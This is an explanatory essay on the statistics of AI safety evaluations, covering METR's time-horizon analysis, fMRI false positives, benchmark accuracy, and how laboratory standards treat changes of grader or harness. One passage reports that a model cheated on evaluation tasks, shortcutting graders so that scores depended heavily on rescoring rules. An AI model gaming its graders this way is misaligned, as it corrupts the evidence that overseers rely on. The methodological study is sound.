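The effect on a safety case would have depended on which horizon it cited. For a strong model, the error overstated the 50% horizon, making it harder to claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. It also understated the 80% horizon, which made it easier to claim that the model can't do long tasks reliably. A reviewer who knew only that "the time horizon was too high" could have misjudged the second claim.

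### Where the curve fits badly

The curve has a flaw that correcting the program did not fix. METR had already warned in January 2026 that the curve's two parameters are too few to fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

Very easy tasks cause a related problem. For a strong model, a steep curve predicts near-certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds or minutes, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model achieves 90%, the likelihood drops sharply, and the program flattens the whole curve to fit those few failures. METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes. Although this strictly improved the model's results, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon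 almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's public data and questioned a different assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They replaced the line with a flexible curve, the same for every model, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

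Nguyen and Fithian's flexible models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight-line model on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimates fell outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the straight-line and flexible models give nearly the same results. The straight-line model's poor fit therefore matters more for the history of AI progress than for a decision about a current AI model. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth that METR reports.

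They also found that repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. METR partly allows for this by resampling whole families of tasks when it calculates its intervals. Someone who treated every attempt as new evidence would get intervals that are much too narrow, as would the developer who sent each request ten times.

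### Several reasonable answers for Claude Opus 4.6

After finding the mistake, METR checked how much its results depended on other choices. It focused on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon of any model it had measured. Few tasks were hard enough to show where this model's success rate drops, so the assumed shape of the curve affected the results more than usual.

METR tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, while others fitted a smooth curve to the data without assuming a formula. Results from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

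To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted results on the omitted tasks. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models had the smallest errors. By METR's figures, this curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, nearly a third below the main estimate. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than separate slopes on all but one of their measures.

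A further check used only private tasks, leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks with public solutions that a model could have seen in training. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most other models changed by less than 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts and its predecessor in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at this type of task and that a handful of tasks can change the result a lot.

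The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 4. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably there because someone overestimated them. A model that passes a task recorded as 20 hours may have passed one that takes 10, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models.

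METR tried to correct for this with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added more random noise to the task lengths, observed how the horizon changed as the noise grew, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. The adjusted horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 36% shorter, but METR can't rule out a true reduction between 0 and 60%.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
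|---|---|
| Corrected logistic curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | roughly 10 to 11 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Every alternative here gives a shorter horizon than the main estimate, so the main estimate is probably too high. METR points out that the alternatives generally stay within the main estimate's confidence interval, but that interval is very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval METR originally published ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

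METR considers the choice of tasks a greater source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Its intervals support this view, since resampling the tasks often changes a horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction, while the regularisation mistake changed it by 20% at most. But the two are connected, because the suite has no task longer than 30 hours and the analysis has to make up for the missing data by assuming a shape for the curve. More sophisticated code would not solve this problem. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its current results, saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

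### False positives in brain imaging

A longer dispute among neuroscientists about analysis software shows how much of an error can come from each kind of fault. Functional MRI records a signal related to blood flow in many thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Software looks for regions where the signal changes while people perform a task. With so many voxels, some will appear to respond by chance. The packages therefore set their thresholds so that only 5% of analyses should report any response when there is none.

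Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, checked whether the packages achieved this. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task on an invented schedule, so any response the software found had to be false. They also divided healthy people into groups at random and looked for differences between the groups. They ran 3 million analyses in total.

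The packages did well when they tested each voxel separately but badly with a more popular method, which keeps all voxels above a threshold and then tests whether neighbouring ones form a cluster too large to be due to chance. This method gave false findings in up to 70% of analyses. Most tests had false findings in 5% to 15% of analyses with a strict threshold and 15% to 40% with a loose one, according to a summary by Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*.

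*Cluster failure* traces most of the problem to the packages' assumption that the similarity between the noise in two voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve. In real brains it falls off more slowly, so noise alone produces larger clusters than the packages' model predicts. A permutation test, which shuffles the real data repeatedly to see what chance can produce, does not need this assumption and came close to the intended 5% in comparisons between two groups.

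During the tests, Eklund and colleagues also discovered a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, one of the packages. The bug explained little of the problem, although headlines collected in Neuroskeptic's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) blamed "a bug" for calling 15 years of brain research into question. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, ran the old and repaired versions on the same data and found that the bug had added 1 to 2 percentage points to the false-positive rate at the strict threshold and 3 to 5 points at the loose one. At the loose threshold, describing the noise better reduced false positives much more than repairing the bug did.

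The choice of threshold mattered at least as much as either fault, and many researchers may not have thought about it. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that users of FSL, another package, mostly applied the loose threshold, which was the default.

Cox and colleagues object, fairly, that Eklund's team publicised the worst of more than 3,000 results. By the same standard, they say, the permutation test had a false-positive rate of "up to 40%". Flandin and Friston (2017) argue in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the cluster method fails only with a loose threshold, as its theory predicts. Eklund's team withdrew a sentence suggesting that the problem affected some 40,000 studies. Nichols estimates in *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016) that about 3,500 papers used the loose threshold.

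The second objection is weaker. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, repeated the work with more realistic task schedules and still found too many false positives, in some data even with the strict threshold. Someone who relies on a particular analysis needs the error rate for the settings they used, rather than the worst result or the median.

The follow-up also tested whether a stricter significance level would help. Lowering the permitted false-positive rate from 5% to 1% should have reduced the number of false findings by 80%, but it reduced them by only about 31%. If the statistical model is wrong about rare events, requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% therefore gives an analyst much less extra protection against false findings than expected.

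### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

Analysis code can also correctly calculate a different quantity from the one in the safety claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the test might have included.

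Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. Suppose a model always answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and never the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and rerunning the test would give the same score. But another 100 questions of the same kind might include 15 or 25 that the model can't answer, so the estimate of its generalised accuracy is 80% with a margin of error of about 8 points.

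With *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the variances of the two estimates are:

benchmark variance = *W* ÷ (*n* × *k*)

generalised variance = *B* ÷ *n* + *W* ÷ (*n* × *k*)

*W* measures how much the model's results vary between attempts at the same question, and *B* measures how much its success rate varies between questions. More attempts reduce only the part that contains *W*, so an evaluator needs more questions to reduce the rest. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

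The developer's claim covers a whole defined set of requests, so the developer needs the generalised figure. Sending 10,000 different requests once each suits this purpose, and the ordinary formula for a simple average gives a valid interval. If the claim covered only these 10,000 requests, the interval could be narrower, but the claim would be of little use to anyone deciding on a public release.

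Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over that distribution to obtain generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on results from 22 models on three benchmarks. When the assumptions were suitable, it gave estimates similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals.

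Mixed models can also help find faults in a benchmark, because a question that is unexpectedly difficult for every AI model may have a wrong answer key. They can also show differences that an average hides. For example, the tested models scored about 83% on both a set of reasoning problems about small tables of data and a set about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their results were more consistent between attempts but varied more between questions.

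The narrower intervals depend on the assumed distribution of difficulty, and the rate of rare harm depends on the extremes of that distribution, where an evaluator has the least data to check the assumption. Suppose 1% of requests draw a harmful answer half the time and the rest do so 0.1% of the time. The average rate is 0.6%, but the rate for a typical request is only 0.1%. A program that reports the rate for a request of average difficulty, instead of averaging over all requests, would make the model look six times safer than it is. With one answer per request from a single model, the developer also lacks the repeated results that a mixed model needs to separate *B* from *W*, so a simple average is safer.

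### Tests for code and assumptions

A good way to test for coding errors is to invent data with a known answer and see whether the program recovers it. The developer could simulate 10,000 answers with a true harm rate of 0.64%, label them with a simulated grader that has the measured error rates, and add some crashed runs. The developer would repeat this 1,000 times and check that the estimates average 0.64% and that about 95% of the intervals contain that value. Some deviation is normal. Over 1,000 trials, a true error rate of 5% will usually come out between 3.65% and 6.35%, by the calculation in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

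Simulating data from planted values would have been a good test of METR's program, because the program would have consistently returned slopes that were too shallow. The simulated dataset has to be about as large as the real one, though. The log-likelihood grows with the amount of data while the penalty does not, so a test with a million simulated attempts could have missed the mistake.

Simulated data usually shares the assumptions of the code that it tests. AFNI's cluster program simulated noise that followed a bell curve, which the noise in real brain scans does not. To check whether the code's assumptions fit real data, an analyst needs real data in which the right answer is known, such as the resting scans. To test code that compares two versions of the chat model, the developer could take answers from just one version, divide the requests into two groups at random and test for a difference.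 The code should find a significant difference in about 5% of such splits. If each request had ten identically labeled answers and the code treated them as independent, it would find a significant difference in roughly half of the splits.

For a claim about a threshold, the most useful test case is a model that only just fails. The developer could assemble many sets of real, human-labelled answers in which exactly 1% are harmful, pass them through the grader and the analysis code, and count how often the code supports the claim that the rate is below 1%. If the analysis allows a 5% chance of error, this should happen in no more than about one set in 20. The developer has only a few dozen confirmed harmful answers, so the same ones would appear in many of the sets, and the test would be weaker for kinds of harm that those answers don't include.

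Real data may also contain effects that nobody expected. In one of the three collections of scans, even the permutation test gave too many false positives when it looked for a response in a single group. Eklund and colleagues eventually traced this to signals from large veins and trained a filter to remove them, after which the rate fell to 5%. When a test fails, someone still has to find out whether the fault lies in the code or the data.

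Another check is to have a second person write the program from the specification without seeing the original. If both programs give the same result to several decimal places, a simple coding error becomes much less likely. Someone who had implemented METR's published formula this way would have found steeper slopes than METR did. Outsiders can run this check because METR publishes its data and code. Reimplementation can't reveal a bad specification, since both programs follow it, and it can miss a mistake that both programmers make. For example, some statistical libraries add a penalty to logistic regression unless the user turns it off, so both programs could include the penalty without either programmer noticing. Using a different library for the second program reduces this risk.

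Where several analysis choices are defensible, the developer should write down the analysis plan before seeing the results. The plan should define the quantity to estimate, how to treat crashed runs and repeated answers, how to calculate the interval, and what result would count against the claim. This guards against picking the most favourable method afterwards, which Fiedler warns about. The developer can still change the plan if it is mistaken, as long as they also report the original result in the safety case.

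A plan prevents selective choices, but the analysis it specifies may still be wrong, so the developer should also report the other reasonable analyses. These don't all deserve equal weight. For instance, METR's comparison on missing task families gives some reason to prefer a shared slope. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)*, the choice of curve hardly mattered, because two different curves ranked models in much the same way and gave similar horizons. That agreement is still too rough to support a claim about a fixed threshold. If the developer's estimate is 0.64% without the 40 crashed runs and 1.04% with all of them counted as harmful, the safety case should give both figures. It would be better still to find out why the runs crashed and send those 40 requests again.

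## When a change of tool is a change of method

A developer validates particular versions of a harness, a grader and an analysis program, and eventually has to replace one of them. In the example, the replacement for the withdrawn grading model flags 90 of the same 10,000 answers instead of 150. The developer could treat the new grader as another copy of the same instrument and report that the figure fell from 1.5% to 0.9%, or treat it as a different way of measuring harm, in which case the two figures are not comparable.

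### Two views of what a method is

Measurement science supports both views. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", and JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* distinguishes the measurement procedure from the measuring system that operates according to it. CEOS's *Procedure of Measurement*, a glossary entry from an international committee on Earth observation satellites, defines the procedure as a detailed description that usually lets an operator carry out the measurement. *7.2.1 Selection and Verification of Methods* reproduces a note from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, that treats "method" as another word for this kind of procedure. A laboratory that replaces a broken thermometer therefore still uses the same method.

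On this view, the developer's method consists of the defined set of requests, the rubric and the rules for counting. The grading model is an instrument, and any model that applies the rubric correctly can replace it.

The opposing view starts from quantities that have no meaning apart from a procedure for measuring them. CCQM (2019), a report from the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, calls these method-defined measurands. Two results for such a quantity are comparable only if they came from the same procedure. Hardness and pH are examples. So is moisture in grain, for which countries prescribe different oven methods that give widely varying results. Another is the amount of a protein in blood as measured by ELISA, a type of test kit that captures the protein with antibodies. Results differ between kits because they depend on the antibodies.

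A language-model grader resembles an ELISA kit more than a thermometer. Two models can both follow the rubric and still disagree about a vague answer on explosives, because the rubric doesn't settle every case. The 1.5% is the share of answers that one particular grader flags, so it has meaning only for that grader. The 0.64% estimates the share that careful human readers would call harmful, which another grader with known errors could also help to estimate. The human labelling procedure defines that share, so a new rubric would change it even if the grader stayed the same.

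A developer without human labels has only the grader's own figure. When a quantity depends too much on the method used to measure it, CCQM recommends defining the quantity more narrowly. For instance, the Kjeldahl test for protein in food measures nitrogen and multiplies it by a factor that varies with the food, so the committee's task group suggests defining the quantity as nitrogen. The developer could likewise claim only that a named version of a grader flags fewer than 2% of answers. This would be accurate, but readers would learn little about harm from it, and nobody could check it after the provider withdrew the grader. CCQM also accepts a method-defined quantity only if it provides a stable reference point over time, which a rented model does not.

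### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires after a change

ISO/IEC 17025 avoids this dispute by basing its rule on the effect of a change. When a laboratory changes a validated method, "the influence of such changes shall be determined", as quoted in *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019) from OLAS, Luxembourg's accreditation body. The laboratory must validate the method again if the changes affect the original validation, but not otherwise. The 2005 edition included this only as a note, and the 2017 edition made it a requirement, according to *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Gap analysis* (2018) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body.

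Larger changes need more validation. OLAS accepts less for a minor modification than for a newly developed method. *Minimum verification requirements for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories*, from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, lists new technology and significant changes of equipment alongside the use of a method outside its intended scope. Swapping one company's language model for another's seems to be at least a significant change of equipment.

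The rules for laboratory software, which *7.11 Control of Data and Information Management* reproduces, are stricter. They cover any system that collects, processes, records, reports, stores or retrieves data. A laboratory must validate the system, including checking that its interfaces work, before introducing it. It must then authorise, document and validate every later change before using it, even a change of configuration, with no exemption for changes that seem not to affect the results.

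The harness's log store and the analysis code would fall under these rules. *Healthcare IT system changes* (2025), from Britain's accreditation body UKAS, reports that some pathology results became inaccessible to family doctors, while others arrived incomplete or in duplicate. Such faults can occur even when the laboratory's chemistry is sound. After moving to a new harness, the developer should therefore count the distinct requests, transcripts and labels at every stage and check that all 10,000 appear exactly once.

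A note in the standard treats off-the-shelf software as sufficiently validated if it is in general use and the laboratory stays within its designed range of application. This helps little with a grader, because even if many companies use the same language model, hardly any use it to apply the developer's rubric. The note applies better to a widely used harness, at least if nobody has modified it.

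The closest precedent for AI evaluation is NATA's *Software and information system performance testing* (2018), which applies ISO/IEC 17025 to laboratories that test software. It defines a test method to include the tools that run the test cases, the way testers use them and the procedures for analysing the results. A new tool therefore changes the method, so the laboratory first reruns a suitable subset of its tests on a reference implementation, which is software with recorded expected results. If it finds a discrepancy, or if the change is major, it must run the complete set before testing any more customers' products. It can't use the tool or test case at fault until it has resolved the discrepancy.

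In place of a reference implementation, the developer has the script that returns prepared answers and a fixed collection of transcripts with human labels. A small update to the harness could go into use once it has processed the prepared answers correctly. A new grading model is a major change, so it should grade the whole collection.

### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, shows how an evaluator can separate two changes made at once. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It revised 53 of the original tasks and left 102 unchanged. It also moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Some models' 50% time horizons changed a lot. GPT-5's rose by 55% to 214 minutes, while that of one older version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

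To find out how much the harness had contributed, METR ran the old tasks in both harnesses with five models, and the new suite in both with three. These are the resulting 50% horizons in minutes, from before METR corrected its regularisation mistake:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | Inspect ÷ Vivaria, old tasks | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
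| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 | – | – |

The published horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. On the old tasks, the new harness lowered it by 7%, to 270 minutes, so the new tasks account for a 19% rise from there. Readers could not tell from the two published figures alone that the changes had opposite effects.

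This kind of separation is only rough. For o3, the move to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new suite, even though two thirds of the new suite is old tasks, some of them revised. The effect of the harness may depend on the tasks, or much of the difference may be due to chance, since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share to the harness.

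METR also ran a paired t-test for each of the five models. The test takes the difference between a model's scores in the two harnesses on each task, then checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. Pairing the scores removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR suggests that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, slightly improved these two models' performance for some unknown reason.

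A similar test for each of the 170 tasks found a significant difference on only three, fewer than the eight or so that chance alone would usually produce. Success rates were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, an imbalance that METR attributes mainly to the same two models.

An argument from inability looks stronger if a change of tool lowers the model's measured horizon, even though the model is the same. On the old tasks, a developer who moved from Vivaria to Inspect would have seen o3's horizon drop from 94 minutes to 78.

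### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

METR reports that its new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but this doesn't show that the harnesses are interchangeable. In the comparison on the old tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 under Vivaria ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes, so a harness that quadrupled the horizon would still have given a result inside it.

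The interval is so wide because it allows for the different tasks METR might have chosen. Both harnesses ran the same tasks, so most of this uncertainty cancels out in a comparison between them. The relevant uncertainty is the variation between runs, which the intervals overstate, as METR points out.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two tools are interchangeable either. It assumes they give the same result and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. A small or noisy study seldom provides such evidence, so the weaker the study, the more likely it is to find "no significant difference". Suppose the developer tries both graders on 100 random answers, and the old one flags two while the new one flags one. This difference wouldn't be statistically significant, but if the same ratio held for all 10,000 answers, the reported rate would halve. With enough answers, a test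 will also detect a difference too small to affect the release decision, such as 0.02 percentage points.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the tools differ by too much unless the data rule this out. Before seeing any results, the analyst fixes an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter to the decision. The analyst then runs both tools on the same material (a bridging study) and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the tools are equivalent for this purpose. A 90% interval is enough because each end acts as a separate test with a 5% chance of error, and both tests must pass. If the interval crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive.

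### An equivalence test on five models

METR did not publish an equivalence test. The arithmetic below, which is not METR's, runs a small one on METR's five pairs of horizons for the old tasks, so it rests on only five models.

The horizons range from six minutes to almost five hours, so ratios are more useful than differences in minutes. The natural logarithms of the five ratios are −0.43, 0.05, −0.19, 0.30 and −0.07. Their mean is −0.067 and their standard deviation is 0.27. For five values, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.13:

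−0.067 ± 2.13 × 0.27 ÷ √5 = −0.067 ± 0.257

Converted back from logarithms, the average ratio of Inspect to Vivaria is 0.94, with a 90% interval from about 0.72 to 1.21.

The interval lies within 0.67 to 1.5, so the results from the five models support the claim that the harnesses agree on average to within a factor of 1.5. They do not support the same claim for a margin of 25%, which allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.25, because the interval extends below 0.8. An ordinary significance test on the same ratios gives a p-value of about 0.6, which does not show whether the harnesses agree to within either margin.

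The right margin depends on the decision. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a factor of 1.5 is about eleven weeks of progress. That hardly matters on a chart that covers six years. But a safety case might argue that a model's horizon is below 4 hours when the estimate is 3 hours 20 minutes. A 20% error would overturn that claim, so a margin of 1.5 would be too wide.

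The test is also about the average over models, while a safety case is usually about one model. If other models vary as these five do, the ratio for a sixth could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.75. Part of this spread is ordinary variation between runs, which METR would also have seen if it had used Vivaria twice. Repeating the runs on the old harness would be a useful addition to a bridging study, because it would show how much of the difference comes from the new tool.

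If the average and spread stayed the same, about ten models would be enough to bring the interval inside the 25% margin. The close match on the new suite is encouraging, but it covers only three models. METR also rounded those horizons to whole minutes, so GPT-4o's ratio could be anything from about 0.7 to 1.

### Changes that alter the quantity

No such test can ensure that the old and new task suites measure the same thing. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better suite. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns that the interval describes how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two suites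 overlap heavily.

METR therefore gave the new measurements their own version number, and its results page shows the two series under separate labels. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, because some of the others were no longer publicly available and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. For the long-run trend, it had to join old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later models, and it notes this beside the result.

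Changing the harness alone can also change the quantity being measured. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores for one model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material the model can draw on at each step.

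Both scores can be correct. The lower one, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure, shows how Astra compares with other models under common conditions. The higher one shows what Astra can do with its maker's own tools. The higher score is needed for an argument from inability, because users may have those tools too. It would be a mistake to present the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% as progress by the model.

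Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on which of three rules it used to score runs in which the model had cheated. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. METR does not regard these figures as robust, and the two longer ones are far beyond the 16 hours that its tasks can measure reliably.

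An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, exclude it or count it as a success. Counting it as a failure measures what the model achieved honestly, though the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut had not existed. Excluding it makes the result depend on the remaining runs, which may not be typical. Counting it as a success measures how often the model satisfied the grader by any means. METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to rescore them. If the reviewers adopted a different rule, the method would change even though the software stayed the same.

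### When the provider changes the grader

A developer knows when it has moved to a new harness, but it may not notice when a provider alters the grading model it rents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same graders and rubrics for all the outputs they compare, but using a model with the same name doesn't guarantee that the grader is unchanged.

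Accreditation bodies hold the laboratory responsible even when somebody else runs the software. NATA expects testers to know about any upgrade to the test environment, down to a service pack on a customer's computer. European Accreditation can accept a contract with an outside provider as evidence of control if the laboratory has set adequate criteria for choosing the provider and is competent to judge whether the provider meets them. The laboratory must still document the software and validate it before use. A small developer is unlikely to persuade a large AI company to delay an update until the grader has passed new tests, so it also needs ways to prevent or detect changes.

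Version pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of using a general name that always points to the latest. This prevents planned upgrades from reaching the developer unannounced, but the provider can still change the serving software, and the protection ends when the provider retires that version. If the grader is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the developer can keep a copy and continue using it after the provider retires it.

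Regular runs on the fixed set of labelled answers can reveal other changes, especially if the developer compares individual labels and not just totals. Suppose the grader normally changes 4 of 2,000 labels between two runs. If 30 labels change, the grader has probably changed, even if 15 changed in each direction and the number of flags is the same. Running the set at both the start and end of a batch also shows whether a change occurred partway through.

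If it did, the results in between are suspect. NATA explains in its gap analysis that ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that discovers faulty work to assess its significance, including the effect on earlier results, and if necessary to notify customers and recall the work. For the developer, this means identifying every safety claim that relied on the affected labels.

The International Network recommends a three-part version number for each evaluation, in which the first part changes with a significant redesign, the second with an addition or adjustment, and the third with a bug fix. Anyone can then trace a result to the version that produced it. But the number depends on the kind of edit, not on how much the edit changes the results. METR's correction of its regularisation mistake was a bug fix, yet it lowered some time horizons by up to 20%, and the corrected results are still called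 Time Horizon 1.1. A reader who finds two Time Horizon 1.1 figures for one model has to check their dates against METR's list of updates.

The developer could avoid this confusion by adding a second label that shows which results are comparable. Harm rates from the first grader would belong to series A. Later harm rates would also belong to series A as long as every change to the grader passed an equivalence test, even if the version number changed. The first change that failed the test would start series B.

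### Bridging the old and new graders

Stored transcripts make a bridging study for a grader fairly easy. The developer can have the new grader label the same 10,000 answers and compare the results with the old labels on file, even after the provider has withdrawn the old grader. Laboratories similarly keep samples to retest, and ISO/IEC 17025 lists retesting among the ways to monitor results. For new analysis code, the developer runs both versions on the stored scores, and any difference comes from the code. A new harness requires new runs of the chat model, so random variation in the model's answers enters the comparison and the study needs more data.

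Suppose the two graders both flag 70 of the answers, the old grader alone flags another 80, and the new grader alone flags another 20. They agree on 99% of answers, which sounds reassuring. But the flagged rate falls by 0.6 percentage points. If *b* answers are flagged only by the old grader and *c* only by the new one, out of *n* in total, the standard error of the difference is:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

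The developer's estimate of the harm rate had an upper end of roughly 0.9% against a threshold of 1%, so a difference of more than 0.1 points could affect the decision. The 90% interval for the fall runs from about 0.44 to 0.76 points, so the graders are clearly not equivalent by this standard. Even if their disagreements were perfectly balanced, they could disagree on at most 36 of the 10,000 answers and still pass.

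The new grader may still be better than the old one. People have already read the 150 answers that the old grader flagged and found 51 harmful ones, so they need to read at most 20 more. Suppose 45 of the 70 answers that both graders flagged are harmful, along with 5 of the 20 that only the new grader flagged. Two of those 5 were among the 4 harmful answers that people had already found in their sample of 3,000 answers the old grader had not flagged. The other two in that sample represent about 7 harmful answers that both graders missed. The estimated total is 51 + 5 + 7 = 63, or 0.63%, compared with 0.64% before.

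The number of flags fell by 40%, but the estimate of harm barely changed. The new grader catches 50 of the roughly 63 harmful answers, about as many as the old one, and raises 40 false alarms instead of 99. If only 30 of its 90 flags had been correct, the flagged rate would have fallen by the same amount while the grader missed more than half of the harmful answers, and only human labels can distinguish these cases.

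Running both graders on new answers for a while before the old one disappears is still worthwhile, because someone may have tuned the new grader's instructions on the stored answers. European Accreditation expects a similar transition period when a new version of a laboratory's standard method replaces an old one. If the standards body has not set the period, the accreditation body should. After that, a laboratory needs a clear reason to use the old version, such as a regulation or current contract that names it. A developer has less control over the timing, since the overlap can last only until the provider retires the old grader.

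### Deciding what kind of change it is

The developer should first check whether the old tool broke its own specification. If the analysis code counted crashed runs as harmless when the plan excluded them, correcting it is a bug fix. The developer reruns the corrected tool on the stored material and replaces every result that the fault affected. NATA's summary of ISO/IEC 17025 gives a sensible model for reporting this, in which a reissued report must identify what has changed, give the reason where appropriate, and refer to the original. An equivalence test has no role here, because agreement with a faulty result doesn't show that the corrected tool works. The developer should make the correction separately from any improvements to the rubric or prompts, so that its effect is visible.

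Fixing a bug in one tool can invalidate the checks on another. If the harness used to cut answers off after 200 words, the developer measured the grader's sensitivity on short answers. Once the harness passes on full answers, the grader has to detect harm in much longer texts, so the developer needs to measure its sensitivity again.

If the old tool worked as specified and the new one is supposed to give the same results, the developer sets a margin based on the decision and carries out a bridging study. If the whole interval for the difference between the tools lies inside the margin, the new tool is an equivalent replacement, and its results can continue the old series with a note of the date and version. The developer should also check the most important kinds of request separately, since a new grader could be better on fraud and worse on explosives while the overall rate stays the same.

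Each replacement needs to match both the original tool and its immediate predecessor. Given enough answers, five successive graders could each have a flag rate 0.08 points lower than the one before and still pass with a margin of 0.1 points. Together they would lower the rate by 0.4 points. The developer can catch this drift years later by storing labels from the original grader.

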